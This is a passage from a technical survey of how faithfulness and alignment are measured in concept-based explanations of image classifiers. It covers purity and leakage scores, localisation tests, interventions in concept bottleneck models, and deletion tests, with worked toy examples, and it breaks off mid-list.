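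That is a clear difference, but it reflects far less overlap than the impure version contains. A network that decoded the slices perfectly would have produced a score of about 75%. The score detects only the overlap that its small auxiliary network finds, so a low score does not prove that a concept is pure.

In a more realistic test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on dSprites, one of them on images in which the background colour matched the class 75% of the time. On normal images, both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the one trained on coloured backgrounds predicted the class poorly and had markedly higher impurity. The researchers conjecture that its concept values also encoded the background colour, which would be leakage that was not visible in the concept accuracy.

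Their other measure, the niche impurity score, measures information spread over several concepts. For each concept, it discards all learned values whose correlation with the label exceeds a threshold, then predicts the label from the rest. The score is the AUC averaged over concepts and thresholds, and 50% means that the remaining values don't help predict the label. Unlike the oracle score, it does not subtract the overlap between the true labels, which probably explains why even the pure version of the artificial data scored 66.3%, against 72.4% for the impure one.

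*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) raises a more serious objection. In the pairs of models it compares, the niche score appears to be anticorrelated with leakage, so the models that leaked more tended to look purer. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both purity scores. The case for the oracle score is stronger, but neither score uses information about where in the image a prediction came from.

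### Whether the model looks at the named part

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compares networks of different depths on a synthetic dataset with two objects. Some networks predicted a concept largely from outside its own part of the image, but neither purity score showed impurity in any of them. The paper's own metrics measure whether a concept's prediction changes after alterations to the input that should not affect it.

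A simpler approach is to draw a heatmap for the concept and compare it with a region that people have marked. In the pointing game, which Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) describe in *xAI-CV*, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside the marked box. NetDissect divides the area shared by the bright region and the marked region by the total area they cover together. If a beak covers 200 pixels and a 600-pixel bright region covers 150 of them, the overlap is 150/650, or 0.23, even though the bright region covers three quarters of the beak.

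Parts seem to be the hardest to locate. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) measured the share of a heatmap's total intensity that falls inside the marked region, using the Broden images and a ResNet50. Its method averaged 0.233 for whole objects and 0.067 for parts, and two earlier methods had similar gaps. Some of the gap comes from size, because even a heatmap spread evenly over the image would score lower on a small part than on a large object.

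### Aysel and colleagues' three metrics

Aysel and colleagues applied tests of existence, place and overall importance to one post-hoc concept bottleneck model on CUB. They started from a ResNet-18 trained to recognise the species. For each concept $j$, they used 100 images with the concept and 100 without it to obtain a concept activation vector $c_j$. The concept's value for image $i$, $\hat{u}_{ij}$, is the image's activation projected onto $c_j$. A linear layer with weights $\theta_{jk}$ then computes the score of each class $k$ from these values. The resulting model classified 59.1% of the images correctly, compared with 75.4% for the original network.

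The concept global importance metric compares a concept's weights across all classes with the labels $V_{jk}$, which give the concept's true value for each species:

$$\rho_j = \cos\big(\theta_{j,:},\, V_{j,:}\big)$$

The score is 1 if the weights rise and fall in exact proportion to the labels, and negative if they tend to move in the opposite direction. One variant replaces the weights with the average concept values per class, and another uses the product of the weights and those averages. The scores varied, and many were close to zero or negative. "Black eye colour" scored −0.63 on weights but 0.82 on average values.

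This may be less alarming than it looks, because a concept's weights also have an arbitrary component. Adding the same amount to a concept's weight in every class changes no prediction, because every class score changes by the same amount. In the toy classifier, where class A beat class B by 7 to 4, adding 5 to the beak's weight in both classes changes the scores to 17 and 14. The margin stays the same, but the beak now contributes 12 points to A and overtakes the water as the top concept. The addition also changes the cosine. For black eyes, which most birds have, the label row is nearly constant, so the cosine mainly depends on whether the weights average above or below zero.

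The concept existence metric ranks concepts by their contribution to the predicted class, $\theta_{jk}\hat{u}_{ij}$, and computes the share of the top $l$ that the label marks as present:

$$\rho_l = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{s=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the label marks concept } q_{is} \text{ as present}\big]$$

$q_{is}$ is the concept ranked in position $s$ for image $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The metric's abbreviation, CEM, also commonly stands for concept embedding model. Aysel and colleagues repeated the test with rankings by weight alone and by concept value alone.

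| Images | Ranked by | Top concept present | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | weight | 39.2% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| All test images | concept value | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| All test images | contribution | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |
| Correctly classified | weight | 48.5% | 46.8% | 44.8% |
| Correctly classified | concept value | 85.4% | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| Correctly classified | contribution | 55.4% | 49.1% | 45.8% |

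Even when the model predicted the right species, the concept most important to its prediction was absent from the label almost half the time. The concept with the highest value in the vector was usually present, so much of the mismatch arises when the classifier weighs the concepts.

Some of these apparent errors may not be errors. A concept with a value of −3 and a weight of −2 contributes +6 to the class. This can sensibly be read as the concept's absence counting in favour of the class, and expert rules for identifying animals use absences too. The existence metric still marks such a concept as wrong, and the published figures do not show how often this happened. An explanation that lists "white throat" without saying whether its presence or absence counted would still mislead the reader, but the fault would be in the presentation, not the concept. Noise in CUB's labels also affects these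 numbers.

For the concept location metric, the researchers make a heatmap by weighting the network's last feature maps $E_i$, which still record position, by the $d$ entries of the concept vector:

$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} c_{jm}\,E_i(:,:,m)$$

The researchers enlarge the heatmap to the size of the photograph and keep the heatmap's brightest pixels. A concept scores 1 if this region contains the marked centre of the matching body part, and the metric averages this score over the top $l$ concepts. CUB marks body parts but not individual concepts, so the researchers matched 89 of the 112 concepts to 12 parts and left out properties such as overall size. The last column of the table gives the expected score of a region of the same size placed at random.

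| Share of the image kept | Top concept | Top 5 concepts | Random region |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| One half | 59.0% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

The heatmaps did only slightly better than chance. Birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so a fixed central region might well have done better than the heatmaps. In a picture of a nuthatch, the heatmap for "grey leg" covered the whole body, and in another picture the heatmap for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg.

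Aysel and colleagues concede that the heatmaps may not locate concepts correctly, since post-hoc bottleneck models were not designed to produce them. They also expect a bottleneck model trained on labels for each image to do better, and warn that a benchmark limited to one dataset could lead researchers to tune their methods to it. The study is good evidence against trusting the concept names in this kind of model without checking them, but it does not establish that other concept-based methods perform as poorly.

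### Whether a vector isolates one concept

The post-hoc models inherit any defect in their concept activation vectors. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson et al., 2024) studies three properties that can make such vectors misleading. It uses Elements, a synthetic dataset for which researchers can easily build their own concept sets.

**Consistency across layers.** Researchers usually train a separate vector for "striped" at each layer. If these vectors all represent the same concept, moving an activation along the earlier layer's vector should change the later layer's activation in the same way as moving along the later layer's vector. Nicolson and colleagues derive conditions under which this fails. It can fail because many networks set negative numbers to zero between layers. Adding 1 to an entry of −2 gives −1, and the next layer receives 0 either way, whereas adding 1 to an entry of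 2 changes what the next layer receives. The same step therefore has different effects on different images, and no single later direction can match them all. This helps explain why TCAV can rate a concept as important at one layer and unimportant at another.

**Entanglement.** If most of the striped pictures in a concept set show animals on grass, the vector may represent stripes, animals and grass together. Kim and colleagues train hundreds of vectors against different random images as a precaution, but this does not remove the error because every vector is trained on the same striped pictures. Nicolson and colleagues propose visualising the associations between concepts so that users can notice the mixture before reading a TCAV score. Using different concept images can also expose it. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept from two image collections had almost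 unrelated directions, which suggests that such mixtures are common.

**Dependence on position.** An activation in a convolutional layer contains separate numbers for each part of the picture, so a concept activation vector trained on images with stripes on the left can miss stripes on the right. The study confirms that position affects these vectors and offers a method for detecting this dependence in a model.

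*Probing the Probes* examines position and entanglement further. In its experiments, classifiers that ignore position and classifiers trained with the concept's outline consistently improved alignment. It recommends measuring how well a concept's response fits the outline and whether the response persists when the image is altered. Both checks take more work than computing accuracy, but they address errors that accuracy cannot detect.

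### Webbed feet and water

Suppose a model has a concept called "webbed feet" that actually responds to water. Of 1,000 test photographs, 180 show birds with webbed feet on water, 20 show birds with webbed feet away from water, 40 show other birds near water, and 760 show other birds away from water. The concept is wrong on all 60 photographs that show webbed feet or water but not both, and right on the rest, so its accuracy is 94%. Its purity scores will probably look good as well unless "water" is on the list of concepts, but it will fail a location test.

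One can call this a failed concept. The explanation "a duck, because it has webbed feet" gives a false account of the evidence, and the model will go wrong on a duck on a lawn or a sparrow at a birdbath. On this reading, the score that matters is the zero on the 60 photographs where the link does not hold. Aysel and colleagues lean toward this view when they write, about a cow, that telling a user hooves were important is not very helpful if no hooves are visible.

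But water can also be a legitimate statistical cue. A birdwatcher who sees a bird swimming far out on a lake can infer that it has webbed feet without seeing them, and she still understands the term. If the label describes the bird rather than the visible pixels, a model that makes the same inference is predicting what the label describes, and a location test penalizes it unfairly. The model should then be scored on its accuracy on photographs like those it will be used on. That score remains valid only as long as webbed feet and water occur together in those photographs as often as they did in the test set.

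The two readings differ only for photographs where the feet are hidden. When the feet are visible, a concept that relies on the water instead is badly aligned on either reading. It would therefore make sense to report two scores, one for images where the part is visible and one for images where it is hidden. In the first group, the concept should also pass a location test, while in the second, a correct answer counts as an inference from context. CUB records which parts are visible, so its users could already do this.

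*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also separates the two kinds of evidence, using lists of valid and spurious properties that the user supplies. The method computes how closely each component of a network matches either list, after subtracting the component's similarity to a baseline. The imagined concept would match "water" strongly and "webbed feet" weakly. The user still has to decide whether water belongs on the spurious list, which depends on whether the model will ever be given images of ducks on lawns.

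## Hidden information and corrections in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model's explanations may be unfaithful even though the model computes the class only from its concept values. Most of these models express a concept as a number instead of a yes or no, and that number can carry more information than whether the concept is present.

Suppose two bird species, A and B, both have white bellies, but the model's "white belly" value is 0.9 for every photograph of A and 0.6 for every photograph of B, perhaps because A usually appears over water. Both values count as "present", so the concept accuracy is 100%. The final layer can learn to predict A whenever the value exceeds 0.75, which classifies every bird correctly. The explanation will be "A, because of the white belly", which is misleading because B's belly is just as white. Rounding both values to 1 removes the difference,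 so the model can no longer distinguish the two species.

This leakage also interferes with corrections. If a birdwatcher sees a white belly in a photograph of B and raises the score from 0.6 to 1, the model's correct answer becomes wrong.

Training does little to prevent this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives cross-entropy as the usual penalty for errors on yes-or-no concepts. For a concept that is present, the penalty is higher for a prediction of 0.6 than for 0.9, but when both halves of the model train together, the gain in class accuracy can outweigh the difference.

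### Early evidence, 2020 to 2022

Koh and colleagues presented corrections, usually called interventions, as a main advantage of the design. They simulated an expert who supplies a concept's true value, then recomputed the class. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

The procedure for CUB was more awkward because the final layer of the sequential and joint models takes unbounded scores instead of probabilities, and no score obviously means "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's scores on the training images for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups in random order. Accuracy rose substantially for the independent and sequential models, but only after several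 groups were corrected. The joint model, the most accurate of the three without corrections, did not improve. A variant that passed probabilities to the final layer responded better to corrections but misclassified 22.4% of the uncorrected images instead of 19.9%.

One joint x-ray model, trained with concept errors at a hundredth of the usual weight, got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. Koh and colleagues concluded that class accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well a model will respond to corrections.

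They also pasted the CUB birds onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own type of background in training, and they shuffled these pairings at test time. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%, so the bottleneck evidently reduced the reliance on background. But the bottleneck models misclassified only 20 to 24% of the original photographs, so their concept values probably still contained considerable information about the background.

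In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested the x-ray models with one concept at a time. A single symptom should predict severity rather poorly. The table compares the models' errors with those of a predictor given the true concept value; lower is better.

| Model | Error with one concept (range over ten concepts) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
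| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten, and much better than the true value of that concept would allow. The model's value for that one symptom must therefore have contained most of the model's information about the severity of the arthritis. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

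On CUB, the joint model's scores for how much each concept mattered to the predicted species agreed only weakly with those of a model given the true concepts ($R^2$ = 0.24). This is weaker evidence than the x-ray result, because many bird attributes occur together, so two sound models could rely on different ones.

Margeloiu and colleagues attributed the problem mainly to joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage even when the first half of the model is trained without class labels. They removed all fours and fives from the MNIST handwritten digits and trained a network to output the probabilities of "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer to both was "no" for every image. A second network, given only these two probabilities, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, whereas the true concept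 values would have allowed only 50%.

This works like the white-belly example, except that the concept is always absent. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how far its image lies from the network's boundary for fours, so digits with different shapes get different values even if none of them is a 4. In the experiment, the "is a 4" values had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which they vary most. Those positions alone distinguish odd from even digits 86% of the time.

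Leakage gets worse when the concept list is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated examples with three independent yes-or-no concepts and labeled an example positive if at least two were true. They then gave the model only two of the concepts. These two determine the class when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the missing concept. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999 by encoding the missing concept in the values of the other two.

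Rounding concept values is an obvious way to reduce hidden information, but it does not remove all of it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on two artificial datasets whose concept labels are uninformative about the class. Models with unrounded values still classified well, while rounding reduced their accuracy to near 50%, as expected for uninformative concepts. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about an image. Twenty such concepts have about a million possible combinations, enough to identify an image quite precisely.

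Another approach is to encode the missing information separately. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez added a side channel, a set of unlabelled units next to the named concepts, so that the named concepts' values no longer had to carry extra information. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues object in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that part of the prediction then depends on units nobody can interpret. Mahinpei and colleagues had also tried an extra unit in their three-concept experiment, but it did not reliably capture the missing concept.

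### Scores for leakage

The early experiments inferred leakage from class accuracy that the concepts could not justify. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* measures it with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For concept $i$ with true value $c_i$ and predicted value $\hat{c}_i$, and for class $y$, the concepts-task leakage score is

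$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The score is how much more information the predicted value carries about the class than the true value does, as a share of the total uncertainty $H(y)$. In the white-belly example, with equally many photographs of each species, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The true value is the same for every bird and carries 0 bits, while the predicted value identifies the species and carries 1 bit, so the score is 1. Rounding the predicted value lowers the score to 0. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more information two predicted values carry about each other than their true values do. A model's overall scores are the average of the first score over concepts and the average of ICL over pairs of concepts.

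The study compares pairs of models that have nearly the same accuracy but respond differently to corrections. In one pair, trained on 3D Shapes, both models predicted all concepts and classes correctly. After the researchers replaced every concept value with the true one, one model's class accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell to about 33%. The second model's concepts had already been right, so the corrections only removed the differences between values such as 0.6 and 0.9. Both leakage scores were clearly higher for this model.

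Across eight datasets and variants, the concepts-task score correlated with the accuracy lost under full correction, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. On CUB the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.44 for the oracle impurity score. The new scores also stayed near zero for models with rounded values and independent training, while the oracle score was about as high for some of these as for models that leaked heavily. This is a good reason to prefer the new scores. But the correlation validates them against intervention results, which are described in the study as an insensitive measure of leakage.

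The scores also help identify what causes leakage. Leakage fell as training put more weight on the concept labels, but it never reached zero. It was higher in models that pass unbounded concept scores to the final layer than in those that pass probabilities. When the researchers removed many of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when a linear final layer had to learn a non-linear task, because the concept values had to make up for what the layer could not compute.

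On CUB, the scores can miss a misleading explanation. The study's true concept values identify the species with 100% accuracy, so they are presumably the class-level labels. A network can match these labels exactly by recognising the species from the background. Its leakage score would then be zero, even though the bellies and wings listed in its explanation had nothing to do with the prediction.

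A score near zero can also mean that the model does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four designs. An ordinary bottleneck model had a concepts-task score of 0.052, the concept embedding model 0.098, and a probabilistic design 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image, not from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run per design, so the order of the two leakiest designs may not hold in other runs.

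*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) developed another measure based on information theory and tested it mainly on synthetic data. The measure's stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information, so results from different implementations may not be comparable.

### Meaningless concept lists

Many newer bottleneck models do not use concept labels. Instead, a language model writes a list of concepts from the class names, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, which represents images and texts in the same space, rates how well each concept fits an image. Without labels, researchers cannot compute the leakage scores above, but they can run a random-concept control, training the same model with meaningless concepts and comparing its accuracy with the original's. If the two are nearly equal, the original accuracy is not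 evidence that the model benefited from the meaning of its concepts.

Tapli and colleagues ran this control as part of CBM-Suite, a set of methods for building and checking bottleneck models. One of their concept lists had 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and another had terms from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. On ImageNet-100, a common type of bottleneck model classified more than 85% of the images correctly with either list, and its accuracy with the random strings was almost the same as with sensible concepts.

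The explanation is a piece of algebra. In these models, a matrix $W_c$ turns the activation $a$ into concept values, and a second matrix $W_f$ turns the concept values into class scores:

$$W_f(W_c\,a) = (W_f W_c)\,a$$

The product of the two matrices is a single matrix, so the model can do what an ordinary linear classifier does. Suppose the activation has two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the best score for some class is $3a_1 + a_2$. One random string has the value $a_1 + a_2$ and another has $a_1 - a_2$. Twice the first value plus the second is $3a_1 + a_2$, so the model can compute the best class score from two meaningless strings.

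Tapli and colleagues attribute the leakage to the linearity, but the number of concepts matters too. A ResNet50's last layer has 2,048 numbers, and 2,500 concept values can preserve all of them, while five could not. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that leakage grows with the number of random concepts.

CBM-Suite addresses this by adding a non-linear step to the part of the model that predicts the concepts, so that the two matrices no longer merge. With this change, replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by about 25 points, from about 85% to about 60%. This is an improvement, because the concept list now matters. But 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes, so much of the accuracy does not depend on what the concepts mean. CBM-Suite also trains the final layer to imitate an ordinary linear classifier, which is meant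 to improve accuracy. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that these models still need to be checked for leakage.

They also propose a way to reject a poor concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts that the vision-language model rates highest, convert the ratings into shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy of those shares. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 have equal ratings.

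| Concept list | ImageNet-100 | CUB | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

The score clearly separates sensible concept lists from nonsense ones on ImageNet-100 and Places365. On CUB, the human-written bird attributes score close to the Roman law list, perhaps because the vision-language model does not respond strongly to fine details of plumage. The score also does not measure whether the finished model uses the concepts as their names suggest, and Tapli and colleagues warn that its values are not comparable between vision-language models.

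### The number of effective concepts

If long lists let a model bypass its bottleneck, comparisons should limit how many concepts it can use. Srivastava, Yan and Weng proposed such a limit in 2024 along with VLG-CBM, a bottleneck model that gets its concept labels from an object detector. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. With $K$ classes and final-layer weights $w_{kj}$,

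$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[w_{kj} \neq 0]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each non-zero weight. If three classes use 4, 5 and 6 concepts, the NEC is 5. To get the accuracy at a fixed number of effective concepts (ANEC), researchers set more and more weights to zero until the NEC reaches a chosen value, such as 5, and measure the accuracy then.

An explanation usually lists about five concepts. If a class score is the sum of 2,000 small contributions, those five may account for little of it, but at an NEC of 5 they account for nearly all of it. Limiting NEC should also make the random-concept control more discriminating, because five random strings per class preserve much less of the activation than 2,500 do.

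*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), which ranks bottleneck models by scores from a panel of AI models checked against human preferences, describes these metrics as a way to study leakage, but they address only part of the problem. The white-belly model has a single effective concept, and its predictions depend entirely on leakage. The digit model of Mahinpei and colleagues needed only two concepts. A low NEC guarantees a short explanation, but the few values in it still need a leakage test.

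### Corrections as a test of faithfulness and usefulness

The advantage of interventions over the other tests is that they test faithfulness directly, by changing the model's computation instead of looking for patterns in its outputs. If an explanation attributes a prediction to a white belly, one can set the white-belly concept to "absent" and see whether the class score falls.

Interventions also measure how useful a model is to the person correcting it. Someone who can recognise a bone spur but is unsure how to grade the arthritis can correct the model about the spur and get a more accurate grade. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but say that careful studies with people would be needed to show this. Their own simulated expert never makes a mistake and answers every query.

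On CUB, the simulation is even more favorable to the model because the corrections come from the class-level labels. The full set of these labels identifies the species perfectly, so each correction also reveals some information about the right answer. Koh and colleagues call their own results optimistic. A birdwatcher who reported only what she saw would probably help less, since the original workers' labels, which are closer to such reports, identify the species much less reliably.

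*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* raises the more basic objection that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak. Its main example is the concept embedding model, which computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects one of them and passes it to the final layer. After a person has corrected every concept, the final layer still receives vectors containing a lot of information from the image.

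These models also receive true corrections during training, so they can learn to store class information in whichever vector a true correction would select. The correction then improves the prediction by supplying this hidden information, and the concept's meaning may contribute little. The study found this effect on CUB and one synthetic dataset but not on three others. It also cites an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90% of CUB's concepts hardly changed the accuracy of concept embedding models.

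A defender of interventions can reply that this objection applies only to models that represent each concept as a vector. In an ordinary bottleneck model, a corrected concept is a single fixed number, so once a person has corrected every concept, nothing the model computed from the image reaches the final layer. High accuracy then shows that the final layer can predict accurately from the true concepts.

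But it does not establish that the model works that way when nobody corrects it. Suppose species A also has a red beak and B does not, and the model answers A if this sum is positive:

$$10 \times (\text{belly} - 0.75) + 20 \times (\text{beak} - 0.5)$$

If the model cannot identify the beak, the beak value is 0.5 for both species, and the model distinguishes them by the hidden difference between 0.9 and 0.6 for the belly. When a person corrects both concepts, the sum is 12.5 for A and −7.5 for B, so the model classifies both species correctly. It therefore gets a perfect score on the intervention test, even though all its uncorrected predictions depend on leakage.

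Leakage can matter even to a user who only wants the right class after making corrections, unless she corrects every concept. In practice she will correct one or two and leave the rest. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade. If the model's value for tumour grade also encodes hidden information about the spread of the cancer, a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly deletes that information.

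The study concludes that a poor response to corrections always indicates leakage, while a good response does not rule it out. The first claim needs qualifying, because a smaller gain from corrections may instead reflect a final layer that is too simple. Koh and colleagues found that x-ray models with a linear final layer gained less than models with a more flexible one, even when that layer was trained on true concept values, but they could not explain why. A fall in accuracy after true corrections is much stronger evidence of leakage, especially if the same layer does well when trained on the true concepts.

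## Faithfulness measured by removing concepts

Correcting a concept in a bottleneck model changes one value and shows whether the prediction changes in response. Deletion tests extend this idea to explanations of any classifier, without needing concept labels. If an explanation ranks water as the most important concept, removing the water should lower the class score more than removing any other concept.

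### The test on the toy classifier

In a deletion test, the researcher removes concepts one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the class score after each removal until none is left. The scores form a curve, and the area under it is the test's result. A smaller area means the score fell sooner, which researchers take as a sign of a more faithful ranking.

In the toy classifier, removing a concept can mean setting its value to 0. Class A's score of 7 consists of 2 points from the beak, 2 from the red wing and 3 from the water. The table compares two orders of removal.

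| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water, beak, wing | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9.5 |
| beak, wing, water | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 11.5 |

The area between two neighbouring points is the average of their scores, so the first order gives 5.5 + 3 + 1 = 9.5. It does better than the second order because it removes the largest contribution first.

An insertion test starts with every concept at 0 and restores them one at a time, most important first, so a larger area is better. Restoring water, beak and wing gives 0, 3, 5 and 7, with an area of 11.5. For the toy classifier, the insertion area adds no information because the deletion and insertion areas of any ranking sum to 21. The two tests can disagree when concepts interact, so it is worth reporting both.

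### Errors that leave the area unchanged

An explanation that wrongly gave all three concepts a weight of 1 would get the same area as the correct weights, 9.5. Multiplying its weights by the concept values gives contributions of 2 for the beak, 1 for the wing and 3 for the water, so the ranking is water, beak, wing. With the correct weights, beak and wing tie, and either order gives 9.5. But using the wrong weights to predict the score of a bird with two more units of red wing would give a rise of 2 points, when the real rise is 4.

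The area depends only on the order of the concepts, so an explanation that gave water a thousand times the importance of the beak would also get 9.5.

The test also ignores the other classes. Once the water is removed, A and B are tied at 4. Removing the beak next leaves A ahead by 2 to 0, while removing the wing instead puts B ahead by 4 to 2. Only removing the wing changes the prediction, but both choices give the same area for A's score. Recording the predicted class instead would show this difference, but would miss every change too small to alter the prediction.

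A third test, μFidelity, does use the sizes of the importances. Fel and colleagues adapted it from research on heatmaps in their framework paper. It removes random sets of concepts and correlates each set's total importance with the resulting drop in the score. If each set contains one concept, the explanation with equal weights has importances of 2, 1 and 3 against real drops of 2, 2 and 3. The correlation is 0.87 instead of 1, so the test detects the error. But the correlation would still be 1 if every importance were ten times too large, or too high by the same amount.

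### Where and how researchers remove concepts

Removing a concept from a real network is less straightforward than setting one of three numbers to 0. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, classify the published tests by the place and manner of removal and by what the researcher records. Besides ACE and CRAFT, their comparison includes three methods whose concepts can involve several directions or come from a different factorisation:

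- MCD, from *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), finds its concepts by clustering activations and taking each cluster's main directions of variation.
- HU-MCD, which Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, developed from MCD, first cuts the images into segments with a general-purpose segmentation network.
- CDISCO finds its directions with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA.

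| Test | Where removal happens | How | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | pixels | grey fill | accuracy |
| MCD | pixels | inpainting | accuracy |
| HU-MCD | pixels | masking | accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | pixels | grey fill | number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | the network's weights | setting to zero | accuracy |
| CRAFT | concept values | setting to zero | class score |

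Ghorbani and colleagues based their tests of ACE on two sets of concepts. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set the network needs to predict the class, and the smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. In the toy classifier, water alone is sufficient, because A then beats B by 3 to 0, and the wing alone is also sufficient. Making the prediction wrong requires removing both. A concept can therefore be sufficient without being necessary, so it makes sense to run both tests.

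The meaning of a bad score depends on where the concept is removed. To remove a concept such as water from the pixels, the researcher must know where the water is, so a bad score may reflect a bad outline instead of a bad ranking. Changing the concept values avoids this problem, but the network then works from a reconstruction of the activation, which lacks whatever the concepts fail to reconstruct, even before any concept is removed. Zeroing weights changes the network itself, so it also affects how the network processes every other image.

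In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) compared four methods with the same pair of tests on 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. Their own method, ConEx, gets candidate attributes from a language model and locates them in the images. It then takes the average activation of segments showing the concept and subtracts the average for segments showing other concepts. The table gives the areas for a ResNet50 and ViT-B, a vision transformer.

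| Method | ResNet50, insertion | ResNet50, deletion | ViT-B, insertion | ViT-B, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 43.74 | 11.28 | 30.18 | 13.70 |
| ACE | 44.89 | 10.82 | 30.97 | 13.15 |
| MCD | 48.16 | 9.56 | 33.23 | 11.93 |
| ConEx | 51.20 | 8.74 | 35.33 | 10.35 |

Higher insertion areas and lower deletion areas are better, and by this standard both tests rank the methods identically on both networks. This agreement is reassuring, although the winning method's developers ran the comparison. On ResNet50, ACE's concepts were removed in order of their TCAV scores for the whole class, while methods with importance scores for individual images could use those. ACE's worse result may therefore be due to its ranking, its concepts or both.

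### Sobol indices in CRAFT

For CRAFT's importance scores, the total Sobol indices, Fel and colleagues scale the concept values $u$ of one image by random factors $m$ between 0 and 1. The class score then becomes $y = g((u \odot m)V^{\mathsf{T}})$, where $\odot$ multiplies each concept value by its factor. The index for concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{m_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{m_i}(y \mid m_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

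Here $m_{\sim i}$ denotes the factors of all concepts except $i$. The numerator is the variance of $y$ when only concept $i$'s factor changes, averaged over many settings of the other factors. The denominator is the variance of $y$ when all the factors change.

For class A in the toy classifier, the masked score is $2m_1 + 2m_2 + 3m_3$. If each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the variances of the three terms are proportional to 4, 4 and 9. Beak and wing each get an index of 4/17, or 0.24, and water gets 9/17, or 0.53. The ranking is correct, but the index exaggerates water's lead, since water contributes only 43% of the score.

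The index becomes more useful when concepts interact. If a class score were the product of two masked values, $m_1 m_2$, each concept would have an index of 4/7. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the variation that the concepts cause together. A derivative at a single point does not account for interactions across the whole range of values.

Squaring also discards the sign. A concept that lowers the class score by 3 gets the same index as one that raises it by 3. If a ranking by Sobol index puts the concept that lowers the score at the top, removing it raises the class score and worsens the deletion area.

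### The optimal importance estimators

Many other ways of estimating importance exist, and in their framework paper Fel and colleagues proved that four of them are optimal under certain conditions. The theorem concerns the penultimate layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If the concepts come from that layer and removal means setting a concept value to 0, the following estimators achieve the best possible deletion and insertion areas:

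- Gradient × input multiplies each concept value by the derivative of the class score.
- Integrated gradients averages that derivative along a path from zero to the actual values before multiplying.
- Occlusion removes one concept at a time and records the drop.
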